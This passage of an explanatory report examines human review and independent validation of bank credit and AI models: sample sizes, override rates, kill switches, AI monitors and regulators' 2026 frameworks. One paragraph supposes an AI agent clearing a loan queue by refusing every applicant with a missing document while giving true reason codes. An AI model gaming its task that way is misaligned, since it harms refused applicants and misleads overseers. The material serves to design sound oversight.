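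Appeals cost the lender little to collect, and applicants often add facts missing from their applications. However, the people who appeal are rarely typical of those with a reason to. If the model wrongly refuses 500 people in each of groups A and B, and 4% of them appeal in A but only 1% in B, the lender will receive 20 justified appeals from A and 5 from B, and could easily conclude that the model makes more mistakes in A. Refused borrowers usually do not know whether the model was wrong about them. Appeals work better for blocked payments, because the customer notices at once and knows whether the payment was genuine.

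No single source is enough, and a small random sample is the cheapest way to cover what the others miss.

### How large a random sample has to be

Let p be the share of decisions with a certain fault. A randomly chosen file is free of it with probability 1 − p, and n such files are all free of it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of at least one faulty file in the sample, the lender has to make this probability 5%:

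(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p).

For p = 1%, this gives 298.1, so the sample needs 299 files. Reading them takes about 50 hours, less than a third of one reviewer's month. For small p, the required sample is roughly 3 ÷ p.

| Share of decisions with the fault | Files needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

In the example, 1% of all decisions are wrong refusals, but they make up 2.9% of automatic refusals and 14.3% of refusals of recent movers. Reviewers therefore need to sample only 104 automatic refusals or 20 refusals of recent movers.

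The formula gives the chance that the sample contains a faulty file, but the reviewer still has to recognise it. If she recognises a share h of faulty files, p × h replaces p in the formula. The reviewer in the earlier training example flagged half of the unfair refusals after her course. At that rate, she would need 598 files to have a 95% chance of flagging at least one case of a fault that occurs in 1% of files. With 299 files, her chance is 78%.

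She also wrongly flagged 16.4% of the sound refusals, so in 299 files she would flag about 49 sound decisions and one or two faulty ones. The staffing plan should allow time for someone to check which of these 50 or so flags are right. A sample without any flags is weak evidence that the model is sound, particularly if nobody has measured how well the reviewer recognises faults.

### Permissions, records and a second reader

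Permission rules can push a reviewer towards one answer. Suppose she may confirm a refusal alone but needs a colleague's signature to grant a loan that the model recommended refusing. If getting the signature takes fifteen minutes, longer than the review itself, granting the loan takes her more than twice as long as refusing it. The signature may be sensible for a large loan, but the lender can reduce the imbalance by also sending a random share of confirmed refusals to the same colleague. Reviewers then know someone may question either answer.

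For each file, the lender needs a record of the model version, the score, the recommendation, the reviewer's decision, the fact that decided it and the time spent. Reason codes are easy to count, but the list may not include the true reason, as happened at Earnest, so reviewers also need a free-text field. If reviewers have to explain only their overrides, agreeing with the model becomes quicker. Asking for a sentence on some confirmations as well would reduce the incentive to agree.

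The FSB draft encourages firms to analyse patterns in overrides and use them to improve both the AI and the oversight process. This helps only if the overrides were right, because a model retrained on them will also reproduce the reviewers' prejudices. When reviewers give the same reason for a cluster of overrides, it is better to have the validator check that reason against repayments.

A second reader is an expensive safeguard whose value depends on how the lender combines the two opinions. If two people each flag 50% of unfair refusals and 16.4% of sound ones, and their errors are independent, then:

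- acting when either of them flags a file catches 75% of unfair refusals and raises false alarms on about 30% of sound ones;
- acting only when both flag it catches 25% and raises false alarms on about 3%.

Reviewers' independence is easily lost. Two reviewers who took the same course may share a blind spot, and a second reviewer who can see the first one's answer may simply agree with it. The second reviewer should therefore record an answer before seeing the first. A second reading of all 5,000 referred files would need another five people, while a second reading of a random 10% would take about half of one person's time.

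### What happens when someone stops the model

The AI Act's list of abilities for overseers includes stopping a system, but this power is of little use without a plan for what happens next. If the lender switches off its model, its five reviewers can process only 4,800 of the 100,000 applications it receives each month, so one month's applications would take them almost 21 months. A manager who knows this will hesitate to stop the model even when there is good evidence against it.

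The FSB draft includes partial stops in its definition of a kill switch, such as a gradual return from automatic to human operation. The lender could stop automatic refusals for recent movers only, but that would send people 7,000 more files a month, enough for seven more reviewers. The lender would need fewer extra reviewers if a validator had already traced the fault to the 30-point deduction. It could then refer only recent movers who score between 570 and 599, because the deduction kept them out of the band. That is 1,000 files a month, enough for about one more reviewer.

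Staff also need to know who may give the order. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority found that some firms deployed AI tools before setting up governance, which left no clear route for challenging decisions, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*.

### What an override rate can and cannot show

Managers often watch the override rate because it is easy to calculate. A rate of 2% may look like proof that the model is good, or that the reviewers are asleep, but it is compatible with both. The rate depends on three things:

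override rate = e × h + (1 − e) × f,

where e is the share of the model's recommendations that are wrong, h is the share of wrong ones that the reviewer overrides, and f is the share of right ones that she overrides. All three invented cases in the table give a rate of 2%.

| | e | h | f | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, alert reviewer | 2% | 90% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
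| Good model, overrides at random | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3.9% |
| Poor model, passive reviewer | 20% | 8% | 0.5% | 18.8% |

Planted files can separate these cases because they measure h and f directly. Rearranging the equation then gives an estimate of how often the model is wrong: e = (override rate − f) ÷ (h − f). With an override rate of 2%, h = 50% and f = 1%, about 2% of recommendations are wrong. This estimate is sensitive to small errors in f. It rises to about 3% if f is really 0.5%, and falls to about 1% if f is 1.5%. Even a test with 400 sound files would leave a standard error of half a percentage point in f.

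The override rate also misses some useful work. For example, a reviewer may notice that an applicant entered her monthly income of €2,400 as her yearly income. Once he corrects the entry, the model recommends approval, so he has changed the outcome without an override. To capture such corrections, the lender should compare the final decision with the one the model would have made from the original application.

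Reviewers' changes may not improve decisions. The lender can check loans that reviewers granted when the model recommended refusal by comparing their repayment with that of approved borrowers who scored just above the cut-off. Refused applicants have no repayments to check, so the lender needs to have a second reviewer read their cases or grant a few loans at random. It should also compare approval rates between groups before and after review, since reviewers can reduce errors overall while widening the gap between groups.

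A change in the override rate is more informative than its level. If the rate halves in the month when managers raise the daily target, reviewers have probably stopped checking cases carefully. If it halves after a model update, the model may have improved, or its explanations may have become more persuasive. The FSB draft sensibly suggests that firms using AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision) investigate both reviewers who always approve and overrides that point to widespread problems with an agent.

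### The US framework of November 2026

On 4 November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, published a framework for its bank examiners called *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title uses the Trump administration's new term for artificial intelligence. According to a summary by the law firm Jones Day, *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026), the framework targets generative AI and agents, while traditional models stay under earlier guidance. The framework would therefore apply to an agent that collects an applicant's documents, judges them and sends the refusal, but not to an ordinary scoring model like the one in the loan example.

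The OCC's framework ranks AI uses by what could go wrong. The OCC notes that a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents (Greenberg Traurig, *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems*, 2026). The framework has four illustrative tiers, from Tier 4, the lowest risk, which covers uses under human control that expose no customer or financial data, to Tier 1, which covers uses with significant autonomy that could affect customers or finances. The OCC does not attach a scoring formula or fixed controls to the tiers, but higher-risk uses may call for tighter limits on autonomy and more substantive oversight.

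Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that, for these higher-risk uses, examiners may ask whether overseers have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. Practical ability is the most useful addition, because a reviewer with full access and authority still lacks it if they have only 90 seconds per file.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes the framework's two forms of oversight. With a human in the loop, a person approves an output before the bank uses it. With a human on the loop, a person actively monitors the system and can intervene. Banks may choose the level of human involvement according to the consequences, the system's autonomy, how easily they can reverse an action, and the volume. Reversibility is hard to judge because a bank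 can reopen the neighbour's refusal, but he may already have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. Monitoring may also cover rare events that could cause serious harm, which is difficult because a reviewer would need to check about 3,000 random files to find a fault that affects one decision in a thousand.

The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. According to Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026), departing from it does not by itself justify a "matter requiring attention", a formal supervisory criticism. Banks must still follow existing law, and records of approvals and interventions can help show whether their oversight worked. The law firms all recommend taking the framework seriously. This advice also brings them business, but examiners may refer to the framework.

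### The Financial Stability Board's draft and final text

The FSB's practices are not binding either. The tenth of the twelve in the June draft concerns human oversight, and the draft listed several forms of it that firms can combine. These range from a person approving every decision, as in the draft's example of a health insurance claim, to a person setting limits for a largely autonomous system. They also include customer appeals.

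The FSB draft defines "human-on-the-loop" more loosely than the OCC, which requires active monitoring. Under the FSB's definition, people intervene periodically or only where necessary, so a bank that checks its automatic refusals once a quarter could claim to have a human on the loop. It could hardly make that claim under the OCC's definition.

The final text followed on 15 October 2026. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, a Reuters story, reports that the FSB strengthened its recommendations on AI agents. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) adds that the FSB kept the factors that determine the intensity of oversight.

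| | June draft | October final text |
|---|---|---|
| What determines the intensity of oversight | Materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability | The same factors, with more intensive oversight critical for higher-risk uses |
| When an agent needs human approval | At checkpoints for high-risk actions, such as payments above a certain value | When it meets clear, risk-based triggers that the firm sets |
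| How firms should regard agents | As "synthetic employees", with adapted staff rules | As systems that "do not reason like humans" |

The last change affects reviewers most. A manager who tells an employee to clear a queue of applications can trust him not to refuse everyone with a missing document. An agent might clear the queue that way, and every refusal would have a true reason code. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a further warning from the final text that agents' actions and capabilities can change when they gain new tools or receive new prompts. A reviewer's experience of an agent may therefore become outdated even if the bank has not replaced the underlying model.

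### Whether people should approve each decision

Some officials doubt that case-by-case approval is the right goal. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in May 2026 executives from the Bank of England and the FSB suggested that keeping firms accountable overall matters more. The staffing figures support their view, since the lender in the example would need 104 people to approve every decision. Most of their work would be confirming sound decisions, a routine that encourages automation bias.

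But an executive who answers for the scoring model would still learn nothing about the neighbour unless somebody sampled the refusals or compared the totals. Having a person approve each decision makes sense where decisions are few, large and hard to reverse, such as payments above a set value. For small loans, the lender gets more from the same working hours by having people read well-chosen samples.

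The American Bankers Association and the Association of German Banks commented on the June draft (FSB, 2026), and the Global Financial Markets Association responded by letter (GFMA, 2026). Banks have an interest in choosing which decisions a person approves, but a fixed rule could also do harm. If every refusal needed a human signature, for example, reviewers could easily comply by spending ten seconds on each file. The final text lets firms set the approval triggers, so its effect on agents depends largely on how strict those triggers are.

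### Using AI to monitor AI

Firms can also handle high volume by having one AI system check another. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* presents the FSB's June draft as a move in this direction, driven by the limits of human review at scale. The FSB wrote that monitoring may in some cases need to be continuous or performed by AI, while firms and individuals remain ultimately accountable.

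One argument for it is that agents may stray from a firm's intentions before staff notice or can intervene. This danger appears in the draft, and TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026) also reports it. For example, a person who needs ten minutes to review a file cannot stop a payment that leaves in two seconds.

The other argument for a monitoring model is that it can check every refusal. In a hypothetical example, the model reads all 35,000 automatic refusals and flags 80% of the 1,000 wrong ones and 5% of the 34,000 sound ones. Reviewers then receive 2,500 files, of which 800 (32%) contain a fault. Reviewing these files would take 2.6 full-time staff, compared with 36 to read every refusal.

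This depends on the monitor making different mistakes from the model it checks. If the lender trained both on the same records, the monitor may also treat a short address history as a good reason for refusal. It would then flag wrong refusals no more often than sound ones, so about 50 of its 1,750 flags (2.9%) would be wrong refusals, no better than in a random sample. Reviewers might still trust the flags more than a random sample and stop worrying about the 33,250 files the monitor did not flag.

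A different team can build the monitor from different data, such as borrowers' later repayments to other lenders, which makes shared mistakes less likely. The lender should also keep sending reviewers a random sample of refusals that the monitor did not flag. A sample of 299 files a month takes less than a third of one person's time to review, and it lets the lender find out if both systems are wrong about the same people.

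## Why validators sit outside model development

The danger of shared mistakes is also one of the main reasons to separate the people who check a model from the people who build it. A validator who misses the same problems as the developer signs off on the model without adding any protection. Bank supervisors in many countries expect some separation between the two jobs, but they differ on how far it should go and on whether validators should look for harm to customers as well as losses to the bank.

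### Why developers miss faults in their own models

Suppose the developer of the nurse's loan model has promised to launch it in September. In August she wonders whether the 30-point deduction for a short address history is too large. Finding out would take six weeks, and she would miss a deadline that her manager and the sales team care about. If the deduction is too large and she leaves it, the people harmed will be applicants she will never meet. Even an honest developer might postpone the question until the next version, and by then the deduction may have been in use for a year.

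Her assumptions would be a problem even without a deadline. She included length of address because she thinks people who move often are less reliable. She tests this by checking whether recent movers default more often than other borrowers. They do, slightly, so she is satisfied. She does not check whether the difference justifies 30 points, because she has never doubted the idea. If she did find the fault, she would have to report her own mistake to the manager who decides her bonus.

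A bank can separate validation from development on its organisation chart and still gain very little, because pressure and shared assumptions need different remedies. A validator with her own manager and pay targets is not under pressure from the September deadline, but she may find the deduction natural if she learned credit scoring from the same textbook as the developers. A validator with a different background might doubt the deduction at once but keep quiet if the head of lending decides his promotion.

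Business managers could also criticise a model, since its results affect them. But the Federal Reserve and OCC warned in their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) that such criticism is one-sided. The guidance, known as SR 11-7, was the main American text on the subject for fifteen years. Managers are less likely to question results that favour them, and they concentrate on whatever affects their own measured performance or pay. A lending manager would soon complain if the model turned away her largest customers, but she has little reason to complain when it turns away applicants whose files she never sees.

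### How much a second person catches

Suppose that the developer and the validator each miss 20% of a model's faults. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If they tend to miss the same faults, the share is higher. For two people who each miss a share p, and whose misses have a correlation of ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if the two always miss the same faults),

share that both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p).

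Here p² is the probability that both would miss a problem by coincidence, and ρp(1 − p) is the probability added by their common blind spots. With a correlation of 0.5, the total is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%.

| Correlation | Faults that both miss | Share of the developer's misses that the validator catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 16% | 20% |
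| 1 | 20% | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.5, three times as many faults reach customers as when the misses are independent, even though each person still misses the same share of faults. The bank could estimate the correlation by planting 50 faults in a test model and giving it to a developer and a validator who have not seen it. If each misses 10 faults and 6 of these are the same, 12% of the faults got past both people and the correlation is 0.5. The true correlation is probably higher, because the test leaves out faults that nobody at the bank would think of.

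Shared blind spots also make a model appear to have fewer faults than it does. When two people check a model, a bank can estimate the total number of faults by multiplying the numbers each person found and dividing by the number both found. Suppose a model has 100 faults and each person finds 80. If their misses are independent, they find 64 of the same faults, and the estimate is correct at 80 × 80 ÷ 64 = 100. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they find 72 of the same faults, and the estimate drops to about 89. Together they have found 88, so the bank would conclude that about one fault remains, when 12 do.

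### A credit model goes through validation

Validation begins when the developers hand over the model with its data, code and documentation. *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), a paper on bank practice by the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, lists what most banks document. The list includes the data sources, the model's settings, the comparisons between candidate models and any justification for using protected characteristics. The validator can use this material to try to reproduce the model. If she trains it on the same data and gets different scores, the code or the documentation contains an error, and there is little point in testing further until she finds it.

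She then examines the design. She asks what the model predicts and why each input should help predict it, and she changes inputs slightly to see how the score responds. In SR 11-7, the regulators advised banks that large changes in output after small changes in input can indicate an unstable model. An applicant like the neighbour scores 590 after 23 months at his address and 620 after 24. One more month at an address doesn't make someone a much better borrower, so the developers have to justify the jump.

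The validator checks whether the borrowers in the past loan data resemble the people who will now apply. She also back-tests the model by comparing its predictions with repayments in a period that the developers did not use. Suppose the model predicted 160 defaults among 2,000 approved borrowers with a short address history, and 100 of them defaulted. Chance would typically move the number of defaults by about 12, so a shortfall of 60 is far too large to be luck. A good year for the economy might explain it, and she can test this by checking the other borrowers. If their defaults match the predictions, the model is too harsh on recent movers in particular.

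Most of the banks that MAS studied assess fairness in a similar order. They list the protected characteristics, check whether the model uses them or, according to a footnote, inputs that correlate heavily with them, and then identify the groups at risk. "Where necessary", they measure how far the decisions disadvantage these groups and justify the use of the characteristics. The weak point is deciding when this is necessary. Time at an address may correlate only modestly with ethnic origin, so a validator who looks at inputs one at a time could reasonably stop before measuring outcomes. But a combination of inputs can also act as a proxy, so it is safer to always compare outcomes between groups.

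The validator can also build a rival model, ideally before she reads why the developers chose their inputs, so that their choices don't influence hers. She then lists the applicants on whom the two models disagree. If the bank's model refuses 1,000 applicants a month whom hers would refer to a reviewer, and all of them moved recently, she can check how each model treats a recent move, since the disagreement alone does not show which one is wrong. Agreement between the models is some evidence for the bank's model, but in 2011 the regulators advised caution about how much reassurance to take from it. A rival trained on the same loans with the same inputs would probably learn the same deduction.

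She may now approve the model, approve it with conditions or refuse it. Under SR 11-7, a bank should resolve a model's significant deficiencies before using it, or use it only under very tight constraints until then. It should reject a model whose deficiencies are too severe to repair. At the nurse's bank, a reasonable condition would be the partial stop described earlier, which sends recent movers just below the cut-off to a reviewer. Before fully launching a new high-risk model, some banks in the MAS study also run it on a limited set of live data or users and check that its human oversight and backup model are in place.

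After launch, the bank tracks the model against thresholds it set during development and validation. Some banks use one threshold as an early warning and another to trigger retraining or a new model. Most also require their control functions to approve significant changes. MAS gives a new model architecture as an example of a change that may need a thorough revalidation. Retraining on more recent data may need only a check that performance has held up, but that check is not enough for fairness. Length of address barely affected accuracy in the earlier search for a less discriminatory model, so a retrained model that had newly picked up the deduction would pass easily.

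Fraud models are even harder to validate because criminals keep changing their methods. Some banks let these models update themselves within limits, for instance by allowing new data but not a new architecture. A validator then approves the update procedure, so a version that nobody has tested may block a customer's payment.

### Who reports to whom, and who can block

In a typical large bank, developers report through a head of analytics to the head of retail lending. Validators report to a head of model risk, who reports to the chief risk officer, who has access to the board's risk committee. The two reporting lines meet only at the chief executive. A committee often makes the final decision on a model. If lending managers hold five of its eight votes, the validator's objection is only advice. She can block the launch if the bank requires her agreement, and her block is stronger if only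 the chief risk officer can lift it, and only in writing.

At the banks MAS describes, developers typically propose how to correct a fault, and validators must agree before the model goes live. Technology, data, legal and compliance staff also sign off. SR 11-7 called for validators to have explicit authority to challenge developers and escalate their findings, and for their superiors to have enough stature to get faults corrected. It suggested looking for cases in which validation had changed a model. If 40 validations in a row changed nothing, either the developers are excellent or the validators are timid, and the bank could plant faults in models to help find out which.

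One bank in the MAS study validated all its AI independently and varied the depth with the risk. Most of the others did so only for higher-risk models and relied on peer review for the rest, usually by another development team in the same unit or reporting line. Peer reviewers did not build the model, but they work for the same manager as the developer and probably learned the trade in the same place, so they will tend to miss the same errors. Using peer review saves money on models that can do little harm. But if the bank rates risk by the size of the loans, a model for small loans can refuse thousands of people and still be rated low-risk.

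### How the American guidance changed in 2026

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC, the federal deposit insurer, jointly issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 26-2, which replaced SR 11-7.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Effective challenge needs | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, "sufficient independence", and organisational standing and influence |
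| Validators | "A degree of independence", generally with no stake in the result | Technical knowledge; quality depends on rigour, not on organisational structure |
| Pay and reporting lines | Means of supporting independence | Reporting lines appear as a possible source of conflicting incentives |
| A serious fault | No use, or tightly constrained use, until resolved | Adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment may be warranted |
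| Model risk | Adverse consequences, including financial loss, poor decisions and damage to reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
| Generative AI and agents | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The law firm Orrick concludes in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) that the agencies have de-emphasised the independence of validation. That is fair, though SR 11-7 was never as strict as its reputation suggests. Its drafters wrote that independence "is not an end in itself" and should be judged by actions and outcomes. They let developers do some of the validation work if an independent party reviewed it critically. The new sentence about rigour and structure takes this idea a little further. The larger change is that the agencies dropped most of the detail on what makes validators independent in practice, such as their pay, their authority to challenge developers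 and the rank of the person they report to.

The agencies had reasons for the change. Orrick reports complaints that examiners applied the old text more rigidly than intended, especially to small banks, and Davis Polk, another law firm, says examiners long treated it as if it had the force of law. A bank that revalidates every trivial model each year has less time for the one that decides its loans. However, an examiner can find out in an afternoon whom a validator reports to, but has to repeat part of the validator's work to judge how rigorous it was.

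SR 26-2 contains no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it, although the agencies can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, up from the old threshold of $1 billion. A bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validation is complete if it tells the relevant people about the model's limitations and adds suitable controls.

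The agencies excluded generative AI and agents from their model risk guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving". *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, agrees that the old text did not suit these systems but objects to removing it without a replacement. When one agent's output becomes another's input, errors spread, and the old scheme of one owner and one validator per model no longer fits. The OCC's November framework for examiners now covers some of these issues, but it too is non-binding.

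### What is left of fairness checks in the United States

The narrower definition of model risk matters more for fairness than the sentence about structure. The lender in the staffing example has a model that wrongly refuses 1,000 recent movers a month. If reviewers would have granted half of them a loan, at an average profit of €200, the fault costs the lender €100,000 a month, while its 60,000 automatic approvals earn €12 million. The model as a whole is clearly material, so somebody will validate it carefully. But a validator who ranks faults by their cost to the lender would put this one near the bottom, below any error that lets through a few more bad loans.

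The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin that announced SR 26-2, lists among the withdrawn texts an appendix on "Safety and Soundness and Compliance Issues on Credit Scoring Models". Five days after the bulletin, the CFPB published the new Regulation B, in which it states that the federal lending statute does not cover unequal effects. These changes removed two official reasons for American validators to compare outcomes between groups.

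A bank can still treat unfairness as model risk, because fines and lawsuits are financial consequences and the agencies kept their power to act on violations of law. Mortgage law and state law also still cover unequal effects, as the Earnest settlement showed for state law. But unfairness then counts only in proportion to the chance that someone will sue. A fault that disadvantages people who rarely complain, in a state with little interest in enforcement, would count for very little.

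### Britain, Canada, the EU and Asia

The British rule is closer to SR 11-7. SS1/23, a statement from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, took effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital. Firms should have a validation function that is independent of model development and has the standing to provide effective challenge, and a named senior manager should have overall responsibility for model risk. Under the statement, the consequences of model risk include breaches of law and damage to reputation, so it covers a discriminatory model even if the model makes money.

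Canada's guideline E-23, issued by the federal supervisor OSFI, takes effect on 1 May 2027. It covers banks and insurers, and applies to machine learning as well as older methods. OSFI expects someone independent of a model's development to review it, as closely as its risk warrants. The guideline's definition of model risk includes operational and reputational harm.

European banking law is the most specific about reporting lines, but mainly for models that determine how much capital a bank must hold. Systemically important banks need a separate validation unit for these models. Smaller banks may keep validators and developers in one unit if different people do the two jobs and internal audit checks the arrangement. Banks must also use the ratings these models produce when they approve credit, so the rule can apply to lending models too. For other automated credit models, the European Banking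 Authority's 2020 guidelines on loan origination call for procedures to detect and prevent bias. The AI Act lets the provider of a credit-scoring system assess the system's compliance itself, so it adds no outside check.

Singapore has gone furthest in naming unfair refusals of service as a risk. MAS issued its final guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026, covering all financial institutions and all forms of AI. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that firms must have controls against harmful bias and discriminatory outcomes, and should pay greater attention to credit and insurance underwriting, where AI may unfairly deny people a service. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, firms have until October 2027 to meet the oversight and risk management requirements, and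 until October 2028 to meet those for controls over a model's life cycle.

It is less clear how much independence MAS expects. Its November 2025 draft called for independent reviews before deployment, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* lists testing, human oversight, monitoring and change management among the final controls, and says firms may rely on existing governance structures instead of a dedicated AI committee. It does not mention independent review, though the newspaper may have left it out for lack of space.

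India moved in the American direction in December 2026. Mint's *RBI makes bank boards accountable for AI model risks, allows more flexibility* reports that the Reserve Bank of India dropped the detailed requirements of its June draft, set no deadline and allowed models to be used before validation in exceptional circumstances, but made boards accountable. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer argues in *From Principles To Practice* (2026) that regulators are converging in substance and diverging only in form. That may be true of accountability and human oversight, but SR 26-2 and the Singapore guidelines differ in substance on whether a validator should care about a customer whom the bank refuses unfairly but at little cost to itself.

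### The objection that outsiders know less

Developers often complain, with some justification, that validators do not understand the model. The developer has spent a year with the data, and a validator who has three weeks may spend two of them learning what the developer could have explained in an hour. SR 11-7 described the developer as an important but not objective source of information, and called for validators to know the business as well as the mathematics.

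The joint-miss calculation gives a sense of how much ignorance a bank can afford. If the developer misses a share p and the checker a different share q,

share that both miss = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

Suppose a model's developer misses 20% of its faults. If an inside validator also misses 20%, and the correlation between their misses is 0.5, 12% of faults go undetected. An outside validator who misses 35%, independently of the developer, leaves 7% undetected (0.2 × 0.35), and could miss up to 60% before doing worse than the insider. Real outsiders are never quite independent, though. If the outsider's misses have a correlation of 0.2 with the developer's, about 10.8% of faults go undetected, which is barely better than the insider's result. Outside validation therefore helps only if the validators think differently from the developer, and it helps more if they also learn the model quickly.

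One way for a bank to shorten validators' learning is to involve them while the design is still open. At that stage, a developer can drop the address input in an afternoon. After launch, she has to retrain and retest the model and seek approval again, and the bank has to write to the people it refused. SR 26-2 supports early involvement, since it describes effective challenge as running from development to monitoring. But a validator who helped choose the inputs will later be judging her own advice, so the bank can give the final validation to a colleague who stayed out of the early meetings.

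Rotating developers into validation brings in people who know where the shortcuts usually are. A developer who spends two years in validation should not review models she built. She may also go easy on her former manager if she expects to work for him again, so it helps to decide her next role before she starts.

An embedded validator sits with the developers but reports to the head of model risk, who sets her tasks and her pay. She sees the versions the developers discarded, which the final documentation may mention only briefly, so she can judge how much luck explains the fairness ratio of the one they chose. But she also gets to know the developers, and after a year it is harder to tell them that their model is unfair than to tell strangers, even with a separate reporting line. Moving embedded validators to another team every year or two would limit this problem, but they would lose some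 of the knowledge they gain from working alongside developers.

### Small firms and bought models

A lender with only one modeller cannot separate validation from development. Supervisors mostly accept this, and SR 26-2 generally leaves smaller banks to their own internal practices. In 2025 the OCC clarified that community banks need not validate their models every year. Less validation is sensible for the bank's own risk, since a small lender's losses are limited, but being refused by a small lender is no better for the applicant.

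The cheapest substitute is a colleague with no stake in the model, perhaps from finance, who can at least check the totals by group and ask why the model uses a particular input. An outside validator has more skill, but a consultant paid by the head of lending has a conflict of interest because they want to be hired again. It is better if the risk manager or a board member chooses the consultant and receives the report directly.

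Many small lenders, and plenty of large ones, buy their models instead of building them. Under SR 26-2, the principles still apply to these models, even if the bank does not receive the code, the data or the method. Banks in India and Singapore also remain accountable for models that others built. The validator cannot rerun a bought model with the address input removed or inspect the loans the supplier trained it on, but she can test its outputs. If the contract allows test applications, she can submit pairs that differ only in time at the current address. If the score rises 30 points between the 23rd and the 24th month, she has found the deduction without seeing the code. She can also compare approval rates and repayments between groups of the bank's own customers, which requires nothing from the supplier.

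These tests become outdated when the supplier changes the model. Most banks in the MAS study had arranged for suppliers to notify them of new versions, but a supplier may not report a change it considers immaterial. Some banks write a duty to notify into the contract. Banks can also detect unreported changes by running the same few hundred test applications every month, since any change in the scores shows that the model has changed.

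If the supplier will not explain or correct a fault, the bank has to decide whether to keep the model. Under the Singapore guidelines, a firm that cannot bring the risk within its own limits should consider restricting, suspending or replacing the service. A small lender may have no affordable alternative, and the supplier knows this.

No single bank's validator can measure the full effect of a shared model. If eight lenders in a city buy the same score, an applicant whose score is wrongly reduced gets the same deduction from all of them. Each validator sees one refusal and may reason that the applicant can try elsewhere. If all eight validators relied on the supplier's documentation, they will tend to miss the same errors, and eight separate validations may catch little more than one would.

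## What independent control functions achieve and where they fail

Researchers have studied what happens when a separate function in a bank checks the business's decisions. They have mostly measured bad loans and trading losses, which are easier to count than unfair refusals.

### Loan officers and risk managers at a mortgage bank

Berg (2015), in *Playing the Devil's Advocate*, studied about 75,000 mortgage applications at a large European bank. Software graded each applicant, and loan officers could approve the safer loans alone. Risk managers made the final decision on riskier applications. They all worked in one city, never spoke to applicants and relied on the documents the loan officers sent. Loan officers earned more when they lent more, while risk managers had a fixed salary and the bank blamed them for defaults.

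Berg used a rule change to study the effect of risk managers' checks, because the loans they checked were riskier than the rest to begin with. Until April 2009, risk managers checked only loans larger than the value of the home. From May 2009, they also checked applicants with weak grades who wanted to borrow 90–100% of that value. Berg's 2014 slides show how many of the 90–100% loans defaulted within two years.

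| Applicant's grade | Risk manager's approval | Defaults before May 2009 | Defaults from May 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Not needed | 9.4% | 4.4% |
| 6 | Needed from May 2009 | 14.2% | 2.5% |
| 7 | Needed from May 2009 | 17.4% | 3.5% |
| 8 (worst) | Needed from May 2009 | 16.0% | 4.8% |

Defaults fell in every grade, partly because the economy recovered. In grade 5, which no risk manager checked, the default rate fell to 47% of its earlier level. The same proportional fall in grade 6 would have brought its rate to about 6.6%, but it fell to 2.5%, roughly 60% lower. The regressions in Berg's 2014 working paper, which cover all the loans and adjust for differences between borrowers, give almost the same figure. When he compared applicants just above and just below the new cutoff, the odds of default fell by about two thirds.

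Loan officers could have distorted this comparison by adjusting an application until it no longer needed approval. The bank had stored their original entries, so Berg repeated the analysis with those. The effect shrank from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points and became less statistically certain.

Berg attributes the result to opposed incentives and compares risk managers to the devil's advocate, who argued against candidates for sainthood in the Catholic Church. The effect was no larger for inexperienced loan officers, which counts against the idea that risk managers simply knew more, but he had no measure of the risk managers' experience. A second loan officer with the same sales targets might also have caught some bad loans, but the bank did not try this.

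Risk managers approved about 80% of the applications they saw. If 5% of these applicants would have defaulted without a check, and 2.5% of the approved ones did, then 15% of those refused would have defaulted, because 0.8 × 2.5% + 0.2 × 15% = 5%. Berg gives the same estimate and says that loans this risky would very likely have lost the bank money. But on this estimate, 85% of the people refused would not have defaulted within two years.

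### Risk functions that banks chose and risk functions they had to have

Berg's risk managers judged single loans. It is harder to measure what a whole risk department achieves, because banks do not set them up at random. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored large American banks on how strong and independent their risk functions looked from outside. In the 2012 version of their paper, the score combines six items:

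- whether the bank has a chief risk officer;
- whether that officer is an executive;
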